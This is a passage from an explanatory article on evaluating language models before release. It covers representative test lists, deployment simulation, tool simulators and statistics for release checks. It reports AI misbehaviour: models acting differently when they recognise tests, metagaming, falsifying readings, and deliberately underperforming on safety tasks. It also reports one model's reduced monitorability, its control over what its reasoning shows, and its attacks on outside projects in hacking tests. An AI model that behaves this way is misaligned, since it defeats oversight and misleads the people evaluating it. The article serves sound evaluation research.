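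*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), reports a larger mean error of 3.6x, or 4.0x if the grader can't read the model's reasoning. These figures cover only the misalignment categories, such as inventing the results of a tool, while the 2.44x also covers disallowed content. The paper's comparable figures are 2.5x with the reasoning and 3.1x without. The remaining difference probably comes mostly from the choice of models, because the post adds o3 and GPT-5 to the three in the paper, and Sheahan and Carroll say that some numbers differ for this reason. The two lists of categories also differ slightly.

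Both versions suggest that outsiders lose some accuracy by not seeing the reasoning, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the paper. In the post, the loss was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

Estimates from WildChat were much less accurate for behaviours connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories they class as agentic than for the rest. The 37 can't be a simple average like the 3.6x, because if eight misalignment categories average 3.6x, the six agentic ones can't average more than about 4.5x. A few extreme ratios may explain the 37, but Sheahan and Carroll don't say. A second measure, which allows for small counts, also showed significantly larger errors for the agentic categories, so WildChat does seem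 to give worse estimates for them.

This is probably because WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in production, so a list can sometimes reveal a new behaviour that has little to do with the list's subject matter.

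#### Ranking 15 models

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of categories, and ranked the models by how often it found a problem. They compared this ranking with results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations that target severe misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both sets, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

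Such close agreement between very different lists doesn't show that WildChat measures severe misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as invented facts or excessive compliance, may largely determine both rankings. If newer models tend to do better on both tests, that alone would make the rankings similar. There are no production rates for the other companies' models, so nobody knows whether the ranking matches how those models behave in use.

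An OpenAI model may also judge other OpenAI models leniently. Using o3 as the judge reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges could share this bias.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

A newer list of inputs is not always more representative. A later version of WildChat includes public conversations up to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes, found huge spikes in the number of conversations per day towards the end. This activity didn't look like ordinary conversation, so the study avoided most of it by using only data from before September 2024.

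Private traffic also changes while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for typical categories, week-to-week variation within one deployment exceeded the change between models. For the quarter of categories with the most variation, the change between models was larger, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

Some of the weekly variation is probably random. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance. A developer could isolate the effect of users' messages by replaying each week's conversations with the same model and standing instructions.

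A developer choosing a list has to decide how far back to collect conversations. A long period covers more kinds of use and averages out seasonal changes, such as students' homework during term, but a short, recent period is more likely to resemble next month's use. A sensible compromise may be to collect conversations over a long period, give more weight to the recent ones, and test that choice on past releases.

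### Why developers still need hard lists

A deliberately hard list is a poor basis for forecasting ordinary failure rates, but it produces failures in far fewer runs. At GPT-5.4's measured rates, 100 of the Challenging Prompts for harassment would produce about 21 failures. Getting 21 from ordinary traffic would take about 33,000 replies. The hard list is much more useful to engineers who want examples to study or want to check that they have fixed a known fault.

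The difference matters most when a failure is rare and severe. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. Someone who suspects what might trigger the failure can write 50 prompts in an afternoon. If one of them triggers it, the developer knows the model can fail this way and doesn't need a representative list to justify fixing it.

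A developer can also combine the two approaches by sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this with sampling weights. Williams and colleagues suggest this for rare failures. The correction works only for conversations that the developer draws with known probabilities, so the estimated rate has to exclude results from handwritten prompts.

No sample of old traffic is enough when a model gains a new ability. If next month's version can send emails for the first time, no recorded conversation includes an earlier version sending one to the wrong person. Until users start trying the feature, the developer has to rely on test prompts that people write.

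## When behaviour in the test differs from behaviour in use

The firm could test its model on the exact 10,000 letters it will answer and still get the wrong list rate. Suppose the model can look up each customer's account in use, but the engineer running the test forgets to connect the account database. The model invents a balance in 150 answers that would otherwise have been fine, so the measured rate is 3.5% instead of the true 2%. A missing tool can also make a model look safer than it is. If the model can issue refunds in use but not in the test, the test can't reveal whether it would send one to the wrong person.

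### The same model in different systems

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turn this problem into a general argument. They write behaviour in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is everything built around the model (standing instructions, memory, tools, user interface) and C is the context (the users, their tasks and the people overseeing the system).

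They give the example of two medical systems that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The systems behave differently, but a test of the model alone can't distinguish them because M is the same in both. Evidence about M therefore doesn't determine B unless the evaluator fixes S and C or can show that they don't affect B.

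This argument is sound, but the evaluator can still test the model with the S and C it will have in use. The firm can do this for its backlog by running the letters through the same software that will send the answers. Deployment simulation approximates this for future traffic by using real users' messages and conditions close to production, so it answers much of the objection. But the results apply only to the system tested, not to the same model in another company's product or after someone rewrites its standing instructions.

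Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested how much S matters. They collected 180 transcripts from three models, each under four sets of instructions, and two people scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions had been used. One score, from 0 to 2, measured how well the model helped users check its answers. Claude Opus 4.7's average rose from 0.42 to 2.00 when it was instructed to give this help, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Llama-4-Scout responded only weakly and did best as a plain chatbot. The study is small, with about 15 transcripts per combination, but it is a useful warning for firms that change models, because an instruction that fixed a fault in the old model may do nothing for the new one.

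### Files, services and earlier actions

Recorded text is not enough to replay a task in which the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and the results depend on files, outside services and what the agent did earlier. If the new model opens a file that the old one never opened, the record doesn't include that file's contents.

The evaluator could run the new model on the live systems, but the model might then cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Testing on live systems is a problem even when the list contains exactly the inputs the model will receive in deployment. For example, if a company's nightly prompt asks an agent to process the day's orders and mark them as done, a test on the live database leaves the real run with no orders to process.

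Williams and colleagues used a *tool simulator*, a second language model that writes the result each tool call would have returned. They tried it on roughly 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees, drawn uniformly from the runs for which they had the full state of the code. The simulator had access to:

- **The original run.** An identical tool call could get an identical result, including temporary failures such as a lost connection. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The record is less useful when the new model takes a very different route.
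- **A copy of the code from the time of the original run.** The simulator could execute commands in the copy and return the real results, as long as the commands didn't need a network or other outside systems.
- **A database of past tool calls and their results.** These came from other conversations and showed what each tool's results normally look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator could look things up but not change them.

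To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a conversation and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that couldn't tell the endings apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The researchers had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's and the judge's prompts, so the judge was not deliberately weak.

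But GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated tool results, and it may miss its own mistakes. A believable result can also be false. Suppose the new model breaks some code and runs the tests, but the simulator returns a pass. The model then truthfully reports success. In real use, the model would have seen the tests fail and might have hidden the failure. Running commands in a copy of the code mostly prevents this error, but that isn't possible for every outside service.

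Comparing behaviour gives more direct evidence. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real employee traffic.

In the later simulation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used its production Codex software and simulated only the tools' responses. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, so it could sometimes spot the difference. This doesn't show that the simulator got worse, because the judge, the models and the tasks had all changed.

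### One reply or a whole conversation

A recording also can't reproduce how users would respond to the new model. Suppose a customer's second message is just "4471", because the old model had asked for an order number. If the new model answers the first message without asking for one, the recorded second message won't make sense, and a real customer would write something else.

Deployment simulation avoids this problem by replaying one reply at a time, but the new model then always continues a conversation that another model conducted. This could hide faults that build up over several replies. If a model encourages a lonely user to depend on it a little more with every reply, the problem may never become obvious when the earlier replies all come from an older, more careful model.

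OpenAI's category "emotional reliance" covers this kind of behaviour. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 32.1. The error decomposition described earlier suggests that the single-reply method can't fully explain this threefold miss. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, so the effect of those reactions is part of the error from prefixes. That error was at most about 2.5x in any category, so the test environment must account for the rest.

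A rate per reply also doesn't determine a rate per conversation. If 0.1% of replies are faulty and every conversation has 20 replies, the share of conversations with at least one faulty reply could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%. It is 0.1% if every reply in the affected conversations is faulty, and 2% if no conversation has more than one faulty reply.

The evaluator can have another model play the user. OpenAI does this in its tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where the conversation develops in response to the tested model and a grader checks every reply. These simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. To forecast error rates in ordinary traffic, the simulated users would need to react to the new model as real people would, which is hard to check before release.

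None of this affects the list rate if the firm sends one answer to each letter and the job then ends. But if customers write back, the backlog contains only the first message of each exchange, and the list is used as a proxy for all the later messages.

Vishwarupe and colleagues, who audited 16 benchmarks, make a related criticism of tests built from real conversations. One of the benchmarks, WildBench, draws on over a million real chats and includes conversation histories, but it scores only a single response. They conclude that how a test scores answers, not where its data comes from, determines what it measures. None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a system helps users check what it tells them.

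The same criticism applies to deployment simulation, which uses realistic messages but checks only one reply for listed kinds of misbehaviour. It doesn't measure whether a customer could spot a wrong charge, or how many messages it would take to get the charge corrected. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies' direct studies of their deployed systems are not enough, because clicks and retention show whether a system serves the company's goals, not whether its users can verify the answers. They concede that their scoring scheme reflects research on how people interact with computers, and that a different scheme would produce a different audit.

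### How easily a model can recognise a replay

A model may also change its behaviour because it detects that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, a 2026 paper, describes two sources of evaluation awareness: an unrealistic environment and a task that sounds like a test. Replaying real conversations largely deals with the second, since a user set the task, but the environment may still seem unrealistic, for example if a tool returns odd results.

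Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

1. **Detection.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete conversation and classified it as real use or a test.
2. **Voiced awareness.** A monitor read the tested model's reasoning and checked whether it explicitly said that it was in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it would misbehave.
3. **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for reasoning about how someone would grade, reward or monitor the model.

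One study compared real traffic with replays of GPT-5.2 on its own conversations and with six groups of conventional tests. The scheming tests check whether a model will secretly pursue its own aims.

| Source | Approximate number | Detected as a test | Voiced awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 224,000–300,000 | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
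| Scheming tests | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1,000 | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 3,000 | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 809 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector classified almost every conventional test correctly, apparently from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms in real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

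Replayed traffic is much closer to real traffic than any of the tests are. However, the detector saw only one conversation at a time. Even though the overall percentages were similar, it might have been able to tell a real reply from its replay if it had seen them side by side. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, but a new model tested before release has to continue another model's, and it might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

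### Recognising a test and acting on it

The detection measure shows only that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, not that it did so unprompted while working or that this changed its behaviour.

In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the monitor found no voiced awareness, although the detector recognised at least 99.6% of the conversations in each as tests. The 26.8% rate in the table comes almost entirely from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations. By the published figures, the other 14 tests together have a rate of roughly 2%, which is still about 100 times the rate in real traffic.

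Monitors also estimated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real traffic. Most of this difference comes from how often metagaming occurs. If conversations without it scored about zero, those with it averaged about 82 in the scheming tests and 67 in real traffic. However, the monitors based these scores on the model's stated reasoning, which may not be what caused its behaviour.

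Changing a model's reasoning and measuring the effect on its behaviour gives stronger evidence. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites anti-scheming tests in which removing reasoning about evaluation could increase covert actions. Some of the good behaviour in those tests therefore depended on the model thinking it was being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave worse in a test than in use, because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, but the institute doesn't yet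 know how much this explains the attacks. Even a full explanation would be only partly reassuring, because other developers' models have overstepped their instructions after wrongly calling parts of real systems simulated.

### Awareness that the model doesn't voice

Two of the three measures depend on the model writing down its suspicions. The third depends on a detector that may miss clues that a more capable model would notice. A model that recognised a replay from a clue the detector missed, without writing it down, would pass all three.

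The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for another developer's model. Voiced awareness in the safety tests was consistent with the level in real traffic, except in a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report cautions that a lack of voiced awareness isn't evidence that the model is unaware.

Training may teach a model to stop voicing thoughts about grading. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied the reasoning model o3 at different stages of training. In one test, the model has to record readings above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. Between a late stage of training for capability and the released version, falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the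 released model had become honest for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about grading.

A probe that reads a model's internal activations could help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the representation affects their behaviour.

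Comparing a model's behaviour in replays and in use doesn't require reading its reasoning. If a model silently behaves better in replays, replaying it on its own conversations should give a lower rate of misbehaviour than its production rate. The environment check described earlier would detect this gap, unless another error cancelled it out. But a developer can make this comparison only for a model already in use, and the new model may be better at recognising replays than the old one.

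The results for Astra give some reason for concern about this. In the simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. That mixture makes the 0.76% a poor baseline, but it doesn't explain why Astra showed awareness more than three times as often as Sol on the same tasks. OpenAI also reports almost identical rates of metagaming in production and simulation, and the card doesn't explain how this fits with the large difference in evaluation awareness.

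When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unvoiced suspicion still could.

### Graders that read the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders also identify much of the misbehaviour they count by reading the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues define "fabricated facts" as presenting information as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't. If a model stopped writing down its doubts but made just as many false statements, the measured rate of fabricated facts would fall to zero. As with other grader mistakes, the check after release wouldn't reveal this.

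Williams and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They think models' reasoning is generally transparent enough today, but warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Outside researchers already face a version of this problem when they grade replies to public conversations without seeing the models' reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) said that Astra's *monitorability*, meaning how well monitors can detect its misbehaviour, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. According to the system card, this was mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap between the models narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer, but it remained in some tests, including one on destructive actions.

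Astra also has much more control than Sol or GPT-5.5 over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked the models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to reason about the question. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

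These results don't show that Astra hides misbehaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI bases its warning largely on tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence that Astra can conceal the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. But Marcus Williams, first author on the deployment simulation paper, is "very worried" that Astra is deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks it doesn't like, according to Transformer, a newsletter about AI.

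The decline in monitorability could explain some of the forecast reduction in serious problems from Sol to Astra in OpenAI's own coding work, because OpenAI says it determined misalignment by judging the models' reasoning. If both models misbehaved equally often and none of the flags were false alarms, the monitor would have to catch Astra's misbehaviour only 47% as often as Sol's to produce the reported 53% reduction in flags. Some of the improvement is probably real, because that would be a large drop and many serious actions, such as deleting data, are visible in the commands a model runs. But the size of the improvement is hard to judge without knowing how many cases the monitor missed for each model. The correction for grader mistakes described earlier would need a separate false-negative rate for each model.

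A developer can limit this dependence by grading what the model does wherever that is enough. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, although one that saw everything generally did worse. The firm can check an account balance in a letter against its records without knowing what the model was thinking. It is much harder to tell from the letter alone whether a wrong balance was a mistake or a lie.

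## Turning the results into a release check

There is no standard procedure for deciding from measurements like these whether to release a model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The draft was open for comment until March 2026. The firm with 10,000 letters can still write a sound one-page release check, as long as it does so before anyone sees the results.

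### A plan for the 10,000 letters

| Decision | What the firm writes down |
|---|---|
| Target | The number of faulty answers that customers receive to these 10,000 letters |
| List | One file of 10,000 letters, with a posted hash |
| Model | Exact version, standing instructions, temperature and tools |
| Grader | Exact version and prompt, and a written definition of a fault |
| Method | Run every letter once and send the stored answers. Before that, staff read every answer the grader flags and 1,000 random ones that it passes |
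| Tolerable faults | At 95% confidence, no more than 100 faulty answers reach customers |
| Intolerable faults | Nothing goes out until a program or a person has checked it for them |
| Void result | The conditions listed below |

The firm should choose the target first because the other choices depend on it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the two possible targets *benchmark accuracy* (on the list itself) and *generalized accuracy* (on similar inputs outside it) in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST, which published their report, leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. For the backlog, the firm needs only benchmark accuracy. If it also wants to use the model on next month's letters, it should write a second plan. The same results could pass one plan and fail the other.

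Suppose 200 of the answers are faulty. The grader catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 98 good answers. Staff read these 278 answers and rewrite the 180 faulty ones. They then read a random sample of 1,000 from the 9,722 answers that the grader passed, and find and fix 2 more faults. The exact hypergeometric limit is 58 faulty answers among the 9,722. With 2 fixed, at most 56 will reach customers, so the check passes. It would have failed if staff had found six or more faults in the sample. If the firm wants staff to have the option of extending the sample after finding many faults early, it should plan for a confidence sequence from the beginning.

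A limit of 100 makes no sense for answers that give one customer another customer's address. The 56 answers that may still be faulty could include one. The firm needs to check every output for such faults, whatever the estimated rate. A simple program can compare every name, address and account number in an answer with the customer's own record and hold back any answer that doesn't match. Other intolerable answers, such as a cheerful reply to someone whose husband has just died, are harder to detect with a program. Staff would have to read every answer to a letter that mentions a death.

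### What voids the result

A void result is neither a pass nor a fail. It means that the test didn't measure the target. The firm could declare the result void if any of these happens:

- Somebody adds, removes or edits letters after the firm posts the hash.
- The model version, instructions or tools in the test differ from those in the plan.
- The answers that go out are not the stored ones.
- The grader misses too many planted faults.

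For the last condition, staff can write 50 faulty answers, mix them in with the real ones for grading and take them out afterwards. If the grader catches fewer than 40, the result is void. A grader that catches 90% of faults has about a 1% chance of failing this test, while one that catches only 70% has about a 92% chance. The test works only if the planted faults resemble the model's own.

The person who decides whether a condition for voiding a result applies shouldn't know whether the model passed. Otherwise the firm will tend to find reasons to void failures but not passes. The firm should also keep the results of every attempt. Williams and colleagues kept the results for all three versions of their GPT-5.4 forecasts, and their April amendment did not change the categories, measurement window or scoring rule.

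### Comparing an old and a new model

Suppose the firm already has an old model's answers to the same letters, and the new model's answers compare with them as follows.

| | New answer fine | New answer faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Old answer fine** | 9,740 | 60 |
| **Old answer faulty** | 40 | 160 |

Sixty letters newly fail and 40 are newly fixed, so the number of faults rises by 20, from 200 to 220. With b letters newly failing and c newly fixed, the standard error of this net change is

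√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) = √(100 − 0.04) ≈ 10

This is the paired formula that Miller recommends, applied to verdicts of 0 or 1, with the result in letters. If the firm treated the two totals as coming from unrelated sets of letters, the standard error would be √(14.0² + 14.7²), or about 20, and the rise would look like noise. Pairing halves the error here because the models mostly fail on the same letters.

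With the paired error, the result is borderline. The usual 95% interval for the net change is about 0.4 to 39.6, which just excludes zero. *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs that differ, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, because the others carry no information about a difference. With the usual continuity correction, its statistic is

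(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19²/100 = 3.61

This is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level (p = 0.057). The mid-p version of the test, which Arawjo recommends for small evaluations, gives p = 0.046, so a firm that hadn't chosen its test in advance could report whichever result it preferred.

But if the firm is choosing between two stored batches of answers, it needs no test or interval, because the new batch contains exactly 20 more faulty answers than the old one if the verdicts are right. The firm can also do better than either batch by sending the old answers to the 60 letters on which only the new model failed and the new answers to the rest. Then only the 160 letters on which both models failed will get faulty answers.

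If both models would answer the same letters again, only run-to-run noise matters, as with a single model. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers this case unusual and gives examples such as a driving test whose questions are public. A company that runs a fixed set of prompts every night is in the same position.

The paired standard error of 10 also includes the variation between letters, so it errs on the high side for a fixed list. Running each model a second time makes it possible to estimate the standard error without that variation. Suppose the old model's two runs give conflicting verdicts on 30 letters and the new model's on 34. The variance of the difference between the models, with one run each, is then (30 + 34)/2 = 32, for a standard error of 5.7. Averaging each model's two runs lowers it to 4.

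If the letters represent future ones from the same source, that variation counts too, and the standard error for one run is 10. Wang finds that run-to-run noise is typically the larger part of the error in paired comparisons, so averaging over repeated runs still helps. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to 2 to 4 points.

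Before the firm has any results, it can plan with Wang's rule of thumb that the paired variance of the difference between two models' scores is roughly the variance of one model's score. For the letters, this gives a standard error of about 14. Wang's rule comes from ordinary benchmark accuracies, so it may be less reliable for faults as rare as these.

#### The letters that newly fail

A net change of 20 could also come from 1,020 letters newly failing and 1,000 newly fixed, which would be much more disruptive for customers who depend on consistent answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call an input that newly fails a *negative flip*. In one example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor chose the howler monkey. They define the negative flip rate as the share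 of previously correct answers that become wrong. For the letters, this is 60/9,800, or 0.6%.

Some flips are only noise. If each of 100 letters fails half the time, running the *same* model twice will produce about 25 new failures and 25 new fixes. To account for this, Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) runs every item several times and divides the change in the item's score by the standard error of that change. A ratio above 1.96 counts as a reliable change. A firm with only 60 new failures could rerun both models ten times on just those letters with little computation.

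The firm would have to predict which future letters the new model will get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried to do this with measures such as the new model's confidence and how differently the two models rated the same answer, but no measure was best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points (three problems) on HumanEval. They tested small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no reasoning, so the results may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the results suggest that a firm should test the old model as a fallback before relying on it.

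Grader errors can also create a false difference between models, but staff can check for this with little work by reading both answers to the 100 letters whose verdicts differ. They should also read both answers to a random sample of the other 9,900 letters, in case the grader missed a fault in only one of the two.

### How rare a new failure the check can find

The firm's definition of a fault covers only problems that somebody thought of. An audit for unknown problems can miss rare ones, so the firm should work out how common a problem must be for it to expect the audit to find it.

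Williams and colleagues preregistered such a threshold for their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations after release. They assumed that the audit would notice any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most 10 new types, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing any that were above the threshold. This leaves 0.5% for each type, so the threshold θ* is the lowest rate for which

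Pr[Binomial(N, θ*) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10

With N at about 700,000 conversations, θ* is 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate should appear 20 times on average, and it would appear fewer than 10 times about 0.5% of the time.

The assumed number of types makes little difference, since allowing for 100 new types would raise the threshold only to about 0.0034%. The assumption that the audit misses nothing that appears 10 times matters much more. If the audit detected only half of the occurrences and needed to detect 10, the threshold would double to 0.0057%. If it couldn't detect some type of misbehaviour at all, no sample would be large enough. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it detected calculator hacking, which was common. The 0.003% is therefore best read as a limit on what the sample could reveal, not as a proven limit on how often GPT-5.4's unknown faults occur.

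A pre-release check usually uses fewer conversations. With 200,000 replayed prefixes, the same rule gives a threshold of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200,000 replies.

For 10,000 letters that represent future ones, the threshold is 0.2%. If they are the whole deployment and the firm audits every answer, there is no sampling error. Auditors who notice every type of fault that appears at least 10 times could then miss at most nine faulty answers of any one type.

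### Using the list more than once

Suppose the firm tries 20 versions of the model's standing instructions on 1,000 letters and keeps the version with the fewest faults. If all 20 have a true fault rate of 2% and fail on different letters, the best one will show about 12 faults on average instead of 20. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "winner's curse" for the gap between the winner's score and its expected performance on fresh data.

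If those 1,000 letters are the whole job and the firm sends the winning answers, the winner's curse doesn't apply. Customers get 12 faulty answers instead of 20, whether the improvement came from better instructions or luck. But if the firm uses the winning instructions on other letters, it should expect a 2% fault rate again. It could also get more than 12 faulty answers on the same letters if it generates new ones, because the instructions may have won by luck.

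Tuning on the deployment list can also go wrong if the firm relies on the grader to choose the best instructions. An instruction that makes answers sound more confident might make faults harder for the grader to notice without making them rarer. Staff should therefore check the final answers even when nobody will use the instructions again.

When the list stands in for future letters, tuning on it can cause *overfitting*, or adapting to quirks of particular examples. Such tuning is common in machine learning, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). If the firm tests a fixed set of 20 versions, it can correct for this fairly easily by widening its interval to allow for 20 comparisons. Correcting is harder when an engineer reads the failures, adds a sentence to the instructions, tests again and repeats this for weeks. Each version then depends on earlier results from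 the same letters, so the usual error formulas no longer apply.

#### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to use the same held-back data many times. In their method, *Thresholdout*, the engineer can freely study one part of the data but can reach the other part, the *holdout*, only through a program. For the letters, it would work like this:

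1. The engineer measures a new version's fault rate on the open letters and submits the version to the program.
2. The program measures the fault rate on the holdout and compares the two.
3. If they are close, the program only confirms that they are close.
4. If they are far apart, the version has overfitted, and the program returns a figure with random noise added.

The engineer therefore learns very little about the holdout letters, which makes it hard to adapt to them even by accident. The program can check a number of versions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit stays within a limit proportional to the square of that size. This guarantee requires the letters to be independent draws from one source, so it doesn't cover changes in next month's post.

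Dwork and colleagues also suggest a simpler approach: limiting how much information the checks reveal. Suppose the firm runs up to ten checks on a holdout of 5,000 letters, and the engineer learns only whether each version passed. The first version is fixed in advance, the second can depend on one pass or fail, the third on two, and so on. The engineer might therefore submit at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different versions. Dividing the 5% chance of error among all of them raises a simple upper limit on the fault rate from 1.7 percentage points above the measured rate to 3.2. That is a moderate increase for ten checks, but the calculation no longer holds once the engineer reads the failing letters. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves, revealing only the decisions and dividing the chance of error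 among all possible histories of decisions.

#### How much overfitting happens in practice

Reusing a test set often causes less overfitting than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary leaderboard use. When other researchers built new test sets for well-known image benchmarks, accuracy dropped noticeably, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes this carryover as a sign that overfitting wasn't the main cause of the drop.

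This is reassuring about using an old list to rank models, but less so about using it to show that a fault rate is below a limit, because the rates changed on the new image sets. An engineer who reads 200 faulty answers and writes an instruction for each recurring problem also gets far more detailed feedback than a competitor who sees one leaderboard score.

As the simplest protection, the firm could set aside a random 2,000 letters that nobody involved in tuning sees, and use them once, for the final decision. At a fault rate of 2%, the standard error is about 0.31 percentage points. Afterwards the firm can add these letters to the tuning set and set aside new ones from the next month's post. NIST has launched a programme that evaluates AI models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If a list is too small to spare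 2,000 letters, the firm could split it repeatedly, each time choosing a version on one part and scoring it on the other, as *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes. This estimates how well the tuning procedure works rather than how good any one version is.

### When to run the check again

For a backlog with stored answers, a passed check stays valid even if the model changes later. A company that generates new answers every night has to repeat the check when it changes the model, the standing instructions or the tools. Sheng and Lu suggest that changing the instructions could cause negative flips just as a new model does. An instruction that fixes the answer to one prompt may therefore break the answer to another, so the company should rerun the other prompts too.

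If only the grader changes, the firm doesn't need to run the model again. It can use the new grader to score the stored answers of both the old and the new model, which keeps the comparison fair.

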